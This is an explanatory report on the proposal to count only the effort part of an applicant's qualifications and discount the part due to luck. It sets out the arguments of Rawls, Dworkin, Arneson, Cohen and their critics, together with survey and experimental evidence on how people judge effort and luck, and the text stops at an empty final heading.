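# Separating effort from luck in a person's qualifications: the case for it and the objections

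## What does it mean to split a qualification into effort and luck?

Employers, universities and lenders choose among people by their qualifications. A qualification is any trait, skill or record that predicts how well a person will do in a position or meet an obligation, such as repaying a loan. People gain qualifications partly through their own work and partly through good fortune in their parents, schools and health. Luck egalitarians, a group of political philosophers whose founding texts date from the 1980s, hold that inequality is unjust when it reflects luck that people did nothing to invite, and may be just when it reflects choices they are responsible for. Applied to selection, their view suggests dividing each applicant's qualifications into a part due to responsible effort and a part due to luck, and counting only the effort part. This report calls that proposal the split.

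Suppose Ines and Daniel apply for the same job as a junior analyst at an insurance company. Ines's parents paid for a private tutor and supported her through two unpaid summer placements. Daniel's school had no permanent mathematics teacher for three years, and he worked evenings in a warehouse. Ines scores 82 on the company's test and Daniel scores 74. An employer who wants the better analyst and trusts the test hires Ines. An employer who separates effort from luck first subtracts the points each applicant owes to upbringing. If that is 30 points for Ines and 12 for Daniel, Ines has 52 points for effort and Daniel has 62, so Daniel gets the job.

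The subtraction assumes that a person's qualification is a function of two things, q = f(c, e). Circumstance, c, is anything that affects a person's success and for which the person is not responsible. Effort, e, is what the person has done towards a goal and is responsible for. Effort in this sense is narrower than hard work. *Equality of Opportunity for Welfare*, a teaching page from Stanford University, points out that children who would rather play than study do not seem responsible for that choice until they reach a certain age. Some of what a school record shows about diligence may therefore belong to c.

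To take 30 points off Ines's score, the employer needs the function to have the form f(c, e) = g(c) + h(e), where g(c) is the luck part and h(e) is the effort part. It has that form only if an extra hour of effort adds the same amount to q whatever the circumstances. (In calculus, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂c∂e must be zero everywhere.) Suppose instead that an hour of study is worth two points with a tutor and one point without, and that Ines studied with a tutor for 41 hours and Daniel studied without one for 74. Ines would have scored 41 without the tutor, so the tutor accounts for 41 of her points. She would have scored nothing without studying, so the study accounts for all 82. The two shares add up to 123, but her score is only 82. An employer who knew the hours could still compare 41 with 74, but that would compare the two people's efforts without identifying how much of either person's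 qualification is due to effort.

### Which causes of success may count

Philosophers disagree about how much of c should be allowed to affect who succeeds. The least demanding position is formal equality of opportunity, the rule that positions are open to all and go to the applicant with the best relevant qualifications. Richard Arneson, a leading luck egalitarian, gives examples in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*. Under this rule, a firm must advertise its jobs, accept applications from anyone and judge them on their merits. A bank must lend according to the profit it expects from each applicant. A lottery among unequally qualified applicants breaks the rule, even though it gives everyone the same chance.

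Arneson defines the best qualified applicant as the one whose selection would do most for the morally legitimate aims of the enterprise, by means that are not wrongfully discriminatory. By this definition, a law firm may prefer the weaker of two lawyers because her rich family and friends will bring in clients. Her advantage over the better lawyer comes almost entirely from her circumstances, yet the firm may count it under formal equality.

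The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the standard example of what formal equality leaves unchanged, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Equality of Opportunity*. A society attaches great prestige to its warrior class, which used to recruit only from wealthy families. After a reform, anyone may compete, and the examiners choose by physical strength. Wealthy families still take every place because the rest of the population is too undernourished to grow strong. The examiners measure q accurately and without favour, but they have no reason to consider c, which has already determined the result.

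Better food alone would not remove the advantage of the wealthy. In the encyclopedia's extension of the story, warriors also need agility and skill with a sword, and the schools of the wealthy teach both. If the state provides the same lessons in every school, wealthy parents hire private sword tutors. Someone who objects to the original contest has to decide which of these other advantages they also object to.

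In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a principle of fair equality of opportunity. It keeps the formal rule but also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever their class of origin. In the warrior example, this would mean providing food and schooling, and perhaps limiting private tuition, until a poor child with a strong natural build has the same chance as a rich child with the same build. The examiners would still choose the strongest on the day of the contest. Talent and effort both remain legitimate causes of success, although Rawls remarked that upbringing affects how hard people try.

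Luck egalitarians also object to the influence of talent. A child does not choose to have a slight build, but still loses under fair equality. Ronald Dworkin began this line of argument in 1981 with a two-part article, "What Is Equality?", which held that shares of resources should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". A review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains this to mean that people may end up with more because they chose to invest instead of consuming, or to do more profitable work, but not because of their endowments.

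In 1989, Arneson and Cohen both dropped Dworkin's focus on resources. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argued that people should have equal opportunity for welfare, meaning the satisfaction of their considered, self-interested preferences. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, wrote that the egalitarian's purpose is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage", meaning disadvantage that does not appropriately reflect the sufferer's choices. Cohen preferred to speak of "access" to advantage because, in ordinary speech, a weak person and a strong one can have the same opportunities even though the weak person has less access to what those opportunities offer. Under Cohen's wording, personal capacity therefore counts as luck.

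*Equality of Opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2014) credits Elizabeth Anderson, a critic of the view, with later coining the label "luck egalitarianism." Dworkin did not welcome the label. Cohen eventually applied it to himself, as Miller recounts in *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism*.

The table sets out which causes of success each position allows.

| Cause of success | Formal equality | Fair equality | Luck egalitarianism |
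|---|---|---|---|
| The selector's prejudice or family ties | No | No | No |
| Social class, by way of better schooling | Yes | No | No |
| Natural talent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsible effort and choice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The split between effort and luck belongs in the last column. An employer who discounted the help Ines got from her tutor, but not her natural gift for numbers, would be making a distinction closer to Rawls's, at a stage of the process where Rawls did not make it.

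### Brute luck and option luck

Luck egalitarians want to remove only some kinds of luck. Dworkin distinguished option luck, "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", from brute luck, which comes from risks that are not gambles of this kind. Luck counts as option luck only if the person should have foreseen the risk and could have declined it. In his examples, someone who buys a share that then rises has good option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck.

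Both kinds of luck affect working lives. A girl who falls seriously ill at nine and misses most of two school years has bad brute luck. If her examination results at eighteen are weaker because of it, an employer who follows the split should make up the difference when reading them. A student who chooses petroleum engineering while oil prices and starting salaries are high, then graduates just after the price collapses, has bad option luck, since anyone choosing the degree for its salaries should know that oil prices can fall. The few firms still recruiting, or firms in other industries that find the degree less useful, owe him no adjustment.

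Many cases fall between these two. *Justice and Bad Luck*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a farmer with two options, a 75 per cent chance of losing the crop to cold or a 70 per cent chance of losing it to flood. If the farmer takes the first and the crop freezes, the loss follows from a gamble the farmer could have declined. But declining it would have reduced the risk by only five percentage points, so the loss is mostly brute luck. A school-leaver in a declining region, where every course within reach leads to a poor job market, is in much the same position.

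People also make choices from unequal circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity describes Sydney, whose family is rich and who goes to university, and Miriam, whose family struggles to pay its bills and who takes a low-paid job. Years later, Sydney has far better prospects. The gap is partly option luck, because both women chose, but they chose from circumstances that were a matter of brute luck. If Miriam's mother was also gravely ill and needed medicine that only an immediate wage could buy, university was hardly a reasonable option, and Miriam's disadvantage looks more like brute luck even though it followed from her decision. Her lack of a degree could therefore count as effort, luck or a mixture of the two, depending on why she didn't go to university.

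Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck because, as Dworkin observed, buying or refusing it is a calculated gamble. A person who goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck, but if she declined suitable insurance, ending up poorer than others reflects option luck. This applies only if such insurance was available at a reasonable price, and perhaps no policy can make up for the loss of sight.

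The split has a further limit, because insurance can shift responsibility for a loss of money much more easily than responsibility for a loss of skill. Suppose an electrician turns down cheap disability cover and then develops a tremor in her hands. The cover would have replaced some of her income, but it would not have steadied her hands or made her better qualified for the next job. The girl who fell ill at nine could not have bought insurance at all.

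### Positions, pay and the chance to become qualified

A society could also treat money and skill separately, because it could apply the split between effort and luck to who gets a position, what the position pays, or who gets the chance to become qualified for it. Ines and Daniel's employer applied it to who got the position.

Applying the split to pay would not change who gets hired. Formal equality of opportunity doesn't specify what a job should pay, and it is even consistent with every job paying the same. A hospital could appoint the most skilled surgeon while wages and taxes tied income to effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on luck gives a numerical example. Four people differ in talent and effort, and their rewards add up to 80. The one with low talent and low effort receives 10, the one with high talent and high effort receives 30, and the other two receive 20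 each. The entry cancels the effect of talent, while keeping the total the same, by giving 22.5 to each of the two who made a high effort and 17.5 to each of the two who did not. The talented person who made little effort loses 2.5 and the untalented person who tried hard gains 2.5, and all four could keep their jobs.

Rawls's principle mainly concerns the chance to become qualified. Giving poor children in the warrior society food and lessons changes c before anyone has a finished qualification to divide. A policymaker need only ask whether children from different classes have similar chances, which is easier to answer than how many of Ines's 82 points came from her tutor. A university could still use a version of the split when awarding places, such as the economist John Roemer's method of ranking people within groups of similar background.

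In practice, a single decision often settles more than one of these matters. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, point out that whoever wins a job also gains training and experience, which help them in the next competition. The reverse happens with credit. A borrower with a poor record gets a loan at a high interest rate, defaults because of the rate, and applies for the next loan with a worse record. An analyst's job at an insurance company provides a position, a salary and training, so an employer who fills it by separating effort from luck affects all three.

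Most luck egalitarians were writing about something larger than a single qualification. Arneson asks the reader to picture two people at the start of adulthood, each facing a decision tree whose branches are complete life histories. Each sequence of choices has an expected value in welfare. The two people have equal opportunity when their best sequences are worth the same, their second-best sequences are worth the same, and so on, with an allowance for people who through no fault of their own are worse at choosing or at sticking to their choices. Arneson imagines a distributive agency correcting unequal opportunities by sharing out a stock of goods. Cohen likewise wrote about people's access to advantage in general, and asked only that it be as equal as other values permit. A hiring manager who agreed with both papers would still not know how to mark Daniel's test.

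Luck egalitarianism is compatible with unequal chances of getting a particular job, provided that people's prospects are equal overall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rule that allocates only jobs would either fail to make lives equal or have to take account of inequalities outside work. Suppose that Ines has had a painful chronic illness since her teens, which has not affected her score, and that Daniel is in good health. Ines may well have had worse luck overall. If so, an employer who corrected only for the tutor, in order to reduce the effect of luck, would give the job to the luckier person.

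Applying luck egalitarianism to single selection decisions therefore extends the theory. Arif Khan and colleagues, who write about automated decisions, present luck egalitarianism as a view about what may influence the outcome of a fair competition, and they consider the split in that setting before rejecting it. A defender of this extension could argue that discounting luck in hiring and lending would, over time, make whole lives depend less on luck. That is a factual claim, and the split would have to reduce that dependence better than taxes, schools and health care do. They could also argue that each competition ought to be free of brute luck for its own sake, however the competitors' lives go otherwise. This would need a separate argument, because a principle about how lives compare does not by itself imply one about how employers should choose.

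## Why count only the part a person is responsible for?

Luck egalitarians begin their case with each person's starting place in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls described that place as the result of two lotteries: a social lottery, which determines the political, social and economic circumstances a person is born into, and a natural lottery, which determines their biological potential. Daniel isn't responsible for his school's lack of a mathematics teacher, or Ines for her wealthy parents and gift for numbers. Rawls called such facts "arbitrary from the moral point of view", meaning that they give nobody a claim to do better than anyone else.

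The full argument for the split between effort and luck can be set out in seven steps.

1. A person's starting place, including their natural talents, results from the social and natural lotteries.
2. Nobody deserves what a lottery gives them.
3. So nobody deserves their starting place, or deserves to be better off than others merely because of it.
4. Inequality is unjust when it reflects luck of this kind.
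5. Whatever affects how well people do is either luck or a choice for which they are responsible.
6. So inequality is just only when it reflects responsible choice.
7. Jobs, university places and loans make people better off. So selectors should count only the part of a qualification that is due to responsible effort.

Rawls argued for the first three steps. Luck egalitarians add steps 4 to 6, and step 7 extends their view to selection.

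Showing that nobody deserves their starting place removes one defence of inequality, but others remain. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people can be entitled to things they got by luck. A woman whose aunt leaves her a house did nothing to deserve it, yet most people would agree that the house is hers. Anyone who thinks undeserved advantages are unjust therefore needs a further reason. Tan (2008), in *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, offers one, arguing that if people are equals as moral agents, we can hold them responsible only for what follows from their own choices. A follower of Nozick could answer that leaving someone with less is different from holding them responsible for having less.

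Rawls drew another conclusion from the two lotteries. He treated the distribution of natural talents as a common asset, and allowed talented people to gain from their good fortune only on terms that also improve the situation of those who were less lucky. A hospital could therefore pay a gifted surgeon more than an equally hard-working porter if doing so benefits the worst off. Tan adds that Rawls's commitment to equality came from an ideal of reciprocity, under which citizens may impose on each other only arrangements that all can reasonably accept. Rawls used the distinction between luck and choice later, to work out what equality requires. So a reader can accept everything Rawls wrote about the lotteries and still reject the claim that only choice makes inequality just.

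Tan's version of luck egalitarianism is also relevant to the last step, from justice in general to selection. He argues that luck egalitarians should object to institutions that turn natural traits into social advantages, not to the traits themselves. Eye colour is a matter of luck, but it becomes a matter of justice only if institutions give brown-eyed people more opportunities than blue-eyed people. An employer who rewards a natural gift for numbers does turn a trait into an advantage, but Tan is writing about a society's main institutions. Those include taxes, which can offset the advantage without changing who gets hired.

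### Why effort still counts

Arneson and Cohen both rejected the view that everyone should be equally well off because starting places are undeserved. Arneson thought it fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices. Suppose two friends leave school with the same talents, results and family support. One spends the evenings studying for accountancy examinations while the other plays in a band. If the accountant later earned more and the state made their incomes equal, the accountant would be paying for the musician's choice.

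Cohen thought an inequality was unjust when it reflected "myriad forms of lucky and unlucky circumstance" rather than how hard people work or how they weigh income against leisure. A nurse who takes extra night shifts has more money than a colleague on ordinary hours, but less rest. Equal pay would leave her worse off overall, so equality itself is a reason to let her keep the difference. Cohen also credited Dworkin with bringing choice and responsibility, the strongest idea of egalitarianism's opponents on the right, into egalitarian thought. An egalitarian who allows for choice can't fairly be accused of rewarding idleness.

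The nurse's case supports paying people for the burden of their work, which is different from counting what the work achieved. If hours of study matter because they were a sacrifice, a selector would need to know how unpleasant the study was. An applicant who loves mathematics and one who forces himself through it could then deserve different credit for the same hours.

Arneson later gave responsibility a more limited role. In the version of his view that the Stanford encyclopedia describes, a benefit matters more the worse a person's lifetime prospects are and the more that person deserves it. Someone with very poor prospects can therefore have a strong claim even after making little effort. The split between effort and luck doesn't account for such a claim, because it counts only effort.

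Elizabeth Anderson and other critics object that luck egalitarians would abandon people whose unwise choices have left them in severe hardship. Tan replies that the principle governs only how to share what remains after everyone's basic needs are met. This protects the reckless borrower from hunger but gives her no claim to another loan. The theory still depends on people being responsible for some of their choices, which is doubtful if the two lotteries also determine how hard people try.

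### How advantage becomes qualification

Luck egalitarians have a more practical complaint about choosing people by their present qualifications. Even an accurate contest can pass on and enlarge earlier advantages. Arif Khan and colleagues divide this complaint into a "before" problem and an "after" problem.

The "before" problem is that people can use privilege to become better qualified before the contest, as the wealthy families of the warrior society did. A faulty test is a separate problem that is easily confused with this one. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test, which overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates the potential of those who cannot. Formal equality of opportunity already rules that out, because the test measures the wrong thing. If Ines's tutor taught her only how to guess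 well on multiple-choice papers, her employer should discount her score just to find the better analyst. But if the tutor taught her mathematics, she really is better at the work, and formal equality gives the employer no reason to adjust her score.

The "after" problem is that the result of one contest affects the next, as when a high interest rate causes a default. Suppose two people each borrow 10,000 dollars over three years, and each can spare 400 dollars a month. The lender charges the first 8 per cent a year, or about 313 dollars a month. The second has a poor credit record because of an old hospital bill, so the lender charges her 36 per cent, or about 458 dollars a month. The first borrower repays and the second defaults. The next lender will see one clean record and one default, and won't be able to tell from the records that the interest rate made the difference.

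When the first contest was discriminatory, the two problems together can hide the discrimination. Arif Khan and colleagues describe an investment bank that denies women the professional opportunities it gives men. The women end up with fewer responsibilities, smaller portfolios and slower promotions. If the bank then holds a formally fair competition for a senior post, men tend to win it on their records. Over time, the difference in qualifications seems to explain the difference in careers.

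Suppose Priya and Tom join the bank with equal skill, and each year one of them leads a large deal and gains five points of skill from it. For three years a prejudiced manager gives the deal to Tom. A new manager then takes over and always gives it to whoever is better qualified. Tom starts 15 points ahead, so he gets the deal every year, and after seven years of fair management his lead has more than tripled, to 50 points. An auditor who compared only men and women with the same experience would find nothing wrong with the new manager's decisions.

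Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". She was writing about race, and her point was partly legal. American law forbids employers to discriminate in on-the-job training, but lets them choose between people based on the skills that unequal training has produced.

Anderson's position shows that a person can object to the laundering without accepting luck egalitarianism. Priya lost out because she was treated wrongly, and Rawls and even a defender of formal equality would condemn the first manager. Her case doesn't support discounting natural talent. It doesn't show that the bank should adjust her score, either, since the bank could give her the next three deals or compensate her instead. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that people need real opportunities to develop their qualifications, but they also observe that it is too late to provide these once a system is deciding between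 applicants. The split is appealing because a selector can still apply it at that stage.

### Do people judge this way?

Luck egalitarians often rely on the thought that it is plainly unfair for people to do worse through bad luck. Economists have tested how widely people share this thought by asking outsiders, known as spectators, to divide other people's earnings. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026) used more than 65,000 spectators from representative national samples in 60 countries. The workers came from an online labour market. According to an early presentation of the project, *Fairness across the world* (2020), one worker in each pair had 6 dollars and the other had nothing, and the spectator decided whether to redistribute the money. Some spectators learned that chance had picked the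 winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. For a third group, chance again decided, but redistribution was costly.

The researchers measured the remaining inequality on a scale from 0, for an equal division, to 1, where one worker keeps everything. *The world's inequality paradox* (Rutar, 2026) gives averages of 0.366 when chance had decided which worker was richer and 0.678 when productivity had. These correspond to splitting the 6 dollars into about 4.10 and 1.90 in the first case, and 5.03 and 0.97 in the second. The cost of transferring money mattered much less. *Merit or luck?* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the remaining inequality rose by only 14 per cent when half of any money taken from the richer worker was lost.

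Views vary a good deal around these averages. Rutar reports that the study classed 37 per cent of people worldwide as meritocrats, who accept inequality from performance but not from luck. Another 37 per cent were libertarians, who accept both, and 27 per cent were egalitarians, who accept neither. Meritocrats made up 70 per cent of the population in Canada, while libertarians made up 71 per cent in China. Most Chinese spectators let the winner keep a prize won by chance, while most Norwegian spectators divided it equally.

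A count of opinions like this can't establish what is just. If majority opinion decided it, a person could justly keep 6 dollars won in a lottery in China but not the same winnings in Norway. But the results weaken any argument that assumes the unfairness of luck is obvious to everyone. Meritocratic views are most common in Western countries, where Dworkin, Cohen and Arneson worked, so a philosopher there who appeals to intuition may be reporting a local one.

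Unlike these prizes, qualifications nearly always come from luck and work together. *The Merit Primacy Effect* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2023) found that spectators who knew luck and work had both contributed to a pair's earnings consistently gave priority to merit. This differs from the split, under which they would have set aside whatever portion was due to luck.

The public and luck egalitarians also disagree about talent. *The talent paradox* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a large survey of Americans by Björn Bartling, Cappelen, Tungodden and two colleagues. Respondents accepted inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about how much people control each. On this point, American opinion is closer to Rawls's fair equality of opportunity than to luck egalitarianism.

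### When luck changes how hard people work

Effort is hardest to separate from luck when the effort itself depends on circumstances. The economist Peter Andre studied this in a series of experiments with about 9,000 American participants in total. In the main experiment, reported in *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023), he hired workers to find email addresses, a job that takes time but little skill. A lottery set each worker's pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents a task, and workers chose how many tasks to do. Workers paid 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, compared with 5.0 for those paid 10 cents.

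Andre then asked 653 spectators, who broadly matched the American adult population, to divide the joint earnings of a well-paid worker and a badly paid one. Each spectator judged the same seven divisions of labour, from one worker doing all 50 tasks to the other doing all 50. Half the spectators heard that the workers had learned their pay rates only after finishing, so both had faced the same prospects while they worked. The other half heard that the workers had known their rates from the start, which gave the well-paid worker good reason to carry on and the badly paid one good reason to stop.

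With no redistribution, the badly paid worker would have received 31.9 per cent of the money on average. Spectators raised this share to 44.1 per cent when the workers hadn't known their rates, so they corrected for the unlucky rate itself. They raised it to 43.6 per cent when the workers had known, so they gave no extra credit to the worker whom bad luck had discouraged. The estimate rules out an increase of more than 0.8 percentage points, and Andre also found no effect when he pooled three versions of the experiment covering 2,409 people.

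Spectators understood how much the rate affects effort, so ignorance does not explain this result. They guessed that workers would do 3.46 times as many tasks at the higher rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. In another version, Andre told spectators that the rate strongly affected effort and showed them comments from discouraged workers, and they still gave the badly paid worker only 43.5 per cent.

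Spectators did decide differently when they knew what the individual worker would have done. In a further experiment with 945 spectators, workers committed in advance to a number of tasks at each rate, and the lottery then decided which commitment they had to keep. This let Andre tell some spectators what the badly paid worker would have done for 50 cents. Spectators who learned he would have matched his partner gave him 9.7 percentage points more than those who learned he would have done no extra work, which nearly doubled his share. Spectators who were told nothing treated him much as if he would have done no extra work, which Andre calls a "burden of the doubt".

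Spectators disagreed even when they had full information. In one scenario, the well-paid worker did 35 tasks and the badly paid worker did 15, but would have done 35 at the higher rate. Most spectators gave the badly paid worker either close to 30 per cent, his share of the work actually done, or 50 per cent, the share he would have done had the rates been equal. A smaller group left him with the 8 per cent he had earned. From a wider range of cases, Andre estimates that 40 per cent of Americans reward the effort people actually make. One participant who did so explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Another 28 per cent reward the effort people would have made in equal circumstances, about 16 per cent accept any inequality, and 15 per cent always prefer equal pay.

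Separating effort from luck requires the minority view. If circumstances count as luck, then so does the part of a person's effort that circumstances produced, and it seems inconsistent to correct for a low rate of pay while ignoring the work it discouraged. Andre also gives arguments for the other side. People may behave less well if they are not fully answerable for what they do. The worker who did 35 tasks also gave up time that his partner kept, and it is odd to pay someone for work he would have done but didn't. The point about lost time resembles Cohen's concern with how arduous people's labours are, but it does not seem to explain the spectators' choices. When Andre told some spectators that the workers had found the task tedious and others that they had enjoyed it, the popularity of rewarding actual effort did not change.

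Andre also tested more familiar situations with 1,222 people. In one, a white employee and a black employee could each work for a promotion under a boss who had never promoted anyone of colour. The white employee worked hard and won a 10,000-dollar bonus, and the black employee did not try. On average, respondents gave the black employee 14 per cent of the bonus, but those who learned that he would have worked just as hard for a fair boss gave him about 28 per cent. In a separate survey about the same situations, 81 per cent of respondents called the unequal circumstances unfair, yet 96 per cent called the unequal outcome fair.

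Luck egalitarians can take some comfort from these answers, which suggest that many people do not consistently apply their own principles. Andre estimates that more than a quarter of Americans would correct for discouraging circumstances if they were sure of the facts, but not when they are unsure, so their everyday judgements are poor evidence of what they believe about justice. This defence does not work for the 40 per cent who knew the facts and still rewarded actual effort. They disagree with luck egalitarians about what responsibility means, and an experiment cannot settle who is right.

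These spectators all divided money after the work was done. None had to rely on the worker they favoured, as an employer relies on a new analyst, so their choices are only indirect evidence about hiring. Andre expects people who reward actual effort to support measures that equalise circumstances in advance, such as better schools, but to resist compensation once unequal circumstances have led to unequal choices. An employer who raised Daniel's score because his school had discouraged him from studying would be giving the kind of compensation that Andre expects these people to resist.

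## Is effort itself a matter of luck?

Rawls (1999) doubted that people can take full credit even for trying hard. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that the willingness to make an effort "is itself dependent upon happy family and social circumstances", and that character depends "in good part" on good fortune early in life. A child whose parents praise her for finishing a difficult puzzle is more likely to become a teenager who finishes her homework. An employer who separates effort from luck would give Daniel credit for his hours of study, but those hours may therefore owe a good deal to the people who raised him.

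Scholars disagree about how far Rawls meant to go with "in good part", which is weaker than "entirely". Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, takes him to be making a point about evidence, namely that nobody can reliably tell how much of a result comes from causes a person is responsible for. Bertram (2004), in *Rawls against desert*, argues that the passage on character concerns the choice of rules for a whole society. On this reading, Rawls denied that gifted and hard-working people can insist on rules that favour them, but he did not say who ought to get more once fair rules are in place. The political theorist Jacob Levy replied in the comments that many very smart readers take Rawls to deny desert altogether. If Bertram is right, an employer can't cite Rawls as a reason to ignore effort. A more sweeping argument for ignoring effort doesn't depend on what Rawls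 meant.

### Tracing a grade back to its causes

The argument uses the regression principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if the causes of something are a matter of luck for a person, then so is the thing itself. "Luck" here covers everything the person is not responsible for. A second premise is that people are responsible only for what results from their choices.

Suppose Daniel left school with a high grade in mathematics despite having no permanent teacher for three years. This looks like a clear case of a grade earned through effort. An employer could trace the causes of the grade as follows.

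1. Evening study produced the grade. Daniel chose to study, so he seems responsible for the result. Under the regression principle, though, he must also be responsible for whatever led him to study.
2. He studied because he rarely gives up, and because an uncle's career had convinced him that examinations pay off. He didn't choose his uncle's career.
3. His persistence dates from a resolution he made at thirteen to stop leaving things half done. That was a choice, so its causes matter as well.
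4. He made the resolution because a football coach called him a quitter, and because he is the kind of person who takes such a remark as a challenge. He chose neither the remark nor the temperament.
5. His temperament came from his genes and his early care, whose own causes go back to before his birth. He chose none of them.

The employer can now reason forwards again, starting from Daniel's genes and early care. Daniel is not responsible for these, so they are luck. By the principle, his temperament is luck too, and so are his resolution, his persistence, his evenings of study and finally his grade. In general, let C₀ be the causes in place before a person's birth, and let each stage Cₖ cause the next stage, Cₖ₊₁. C₀ is luck, and whenever Cₖ is luck, so is Cₖ₊₁. Every stage of the person's life is therefore luck, including any effort to work harder.

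Hard determinists reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They hold that earlier events cause everything that happens, including human action, and that nobody can be responsible for an action caused in this way. Many philosophers reply that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise, and Harry Frankfurt devised the best-known cases in support of this reply. Suppose a hypnotist was ready to make Daniel study if he wavered, but Daniel never wavered. He could not have avoided studying, yet the decision still looks like his own. Knight (2010), in *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility*, points out that such cases do not weaken the regression argument, on which responsibility requires control over the causes of an act, not the ability to act differently. Chance would not make Daniel responsible either, because he would not have controlled a random event in his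 brain that tipped him towards studying.

If the regression principle is true, Ines's 52 points for effort and Daniel's 62 both fall to zero, the same score as an applicant who never studied. An employer who counts only effort then has no reason to prefer any of the three.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers believe that if nobody is responsible for anything, luck egalitarianism amounts to equality of outcome. A government could then divide money equally, but an employer can't divide one analyst's job between three people. The employer could draw lots, but this would give the same chance to someone who can't do percentages, and if everything is luck, the result of the draw is luck too. Alternatively, the employer could hire the best analyst and leave the state to equalise incomes. Separating effort from luck doesn't help the employer choose between these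 options. The philosopher Susan Hurley also disputed that equality follows, because she saw no clear sense in which equal shares reduce the influence of luck.

### Reasons to reject the principle

Robert Nozick and George Sher argue that if the regression principle implies that nobody is ever responsible for anything, then the principle must be false. We are surely more certain that a driver who races past a school to impress his friends is responsible for doing so than we are of any general claim about causes.

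Thomas Nagel thought this too quick, because he saw the principle as more than a generalisation from a few easy cases. He held that when we apply it to new cases, we are persuaded that the person really lacked control. Many people would agree that a man who commits crimes because of a deprived childhood is not fully responsible for them. Anyone who rejects the principle needs another reason to excuse him, one that doesn't excuse everybody else.

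Selectors face the same difficulty. Suppose Daniel's classmate Kit grew up with a father who hit him whenever he found him reading, and Kit stopped studying at fourteen. Few people would blame Kit the way they might blame a boy who stopped because he preferred video games. If Nozick and Sher are right, some effort is not a matter of luck. But they have not shown which applicants' efforts count, and an employer would need to know that before awarding points for effort.

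*The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* questions whether a critic of luck egalitarianism can consistently object both that the theory rests on doubtful metaphysics and that it conflicts with common moral judgements. The first objection lets philosophy overrule those judgements, and the second does the reverse.

Compatibilists answer Nagel's challenge with an alternative account of responsibility, in which people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier events caused it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility depends on whether the action came from a process that responds well enough to reasons, such as normal deliberation. Daniel passes this test if he would have stopped studying had the school cancelled the examination. A student with severe depression who sees every reason to study but can't open the book does not. Fischer and Ravizza add that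 a person must have gone through a process of taking responsibility, which makes the person's history relevant without requiring that they chose all of it.

Their account again counts Daniel's studying as effort, but it also makes discouraged students responsible for giving up. Suppose a girl learns that no local employer ever interviews pupils from her school, decides that studying is pointless and stops. She was responding to reasons, just as the workers in Andre's experiment were when they did fewer tasks for 10 cents than for 50. A compatibilist can reply that she is responsible for her choice but that the result is still unfair, since she had worse options than other students. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, compatibilists may conclude for this reason that choice justifies little inequality. But an employer who accepted this would have to consider whether she chose responsibly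 and also adjust for the options she had, which may be impossible to separate from her effort.

In Hurley's view, people are responsible only if the process by which they came to respond to reasons equips them to recognise actual reasons reasonably well. They need not have chosen that process, so the search for causes can stop there. This could explain why Kit has an excuse, since his father taught him to see books as a danger when Kit had good reason to read. The Stanford encyclopedia leaves open whether Hurley's proposal, or Fischer and Ravizza's, can handle all such cases.

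Even if it can, excusing Kit does not help him get a job. He isn't to blame for the hours he didn't study, but he still gets no credit for them. An employer who counts only responsible effort would rank him below an applicant whose parents taught her the value of reading, although neither of them chose their parents.

Hurley also used "luck" to mean the absence of responsibility. Metapsychology's review of her book *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge* objects that people don't ordinarily think of luck as whatever doesn't result from responsiveness to reasons. In everyday speech, Daniel can be responsible for studying and also lucky to have become someone who studies. A luck egalitarian who cares about luck in the everyday sense could therefore accept Hurley's account of responsibility and still consider Daniel's advantage over Kit unfair.

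### Could a person have had different talents?

Thomas Mulligan, a defender of meritocracy, argued in 2018 that natural traits are not a matter of luck. He relied on the philosopher Saul Kripke's thesis that a person could not have had a different origin. If a different sperm had fertilised the egg, Ines's parents would have had another child, and Ines would not exist. So there was no lottery in which Ines could have drawn different genes. Upbringing is a matter of luck, because Ines could have grown up in Daniel's house. Mulligan thinks that fair equality of opportunity would stop differences in upbringing from affecting who acquires merit.

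*Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?* rejects this defence. It argues that even if our origin is essential to us, luck still plays a large part in turning inborn talent into merit. Ines could have had the same genes but caught meningitis at two, or been born in a century when nobody paid women to calculate risks. The paper's deeper objection is that Mulligan misses what motivates the worry about luck. One way to put that worry is that Ines did nothing to earn her genes, which is true even if she could not have had any others.

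Mulligan's reasoning also implies that genetic blindness is not bad luck, because a child born with a gene that causes blindness could not have come from a different egg and sperm either. Few luck egalitarians would accept that, since genetic blindness is one of their standard examples of bad brute luck.

The argument also would not justify separating effort from luck. A selector who accepted it would have to count Ines's gift for numbers in full, although she made no effort to get it.

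### Acting without knowing who is responsible

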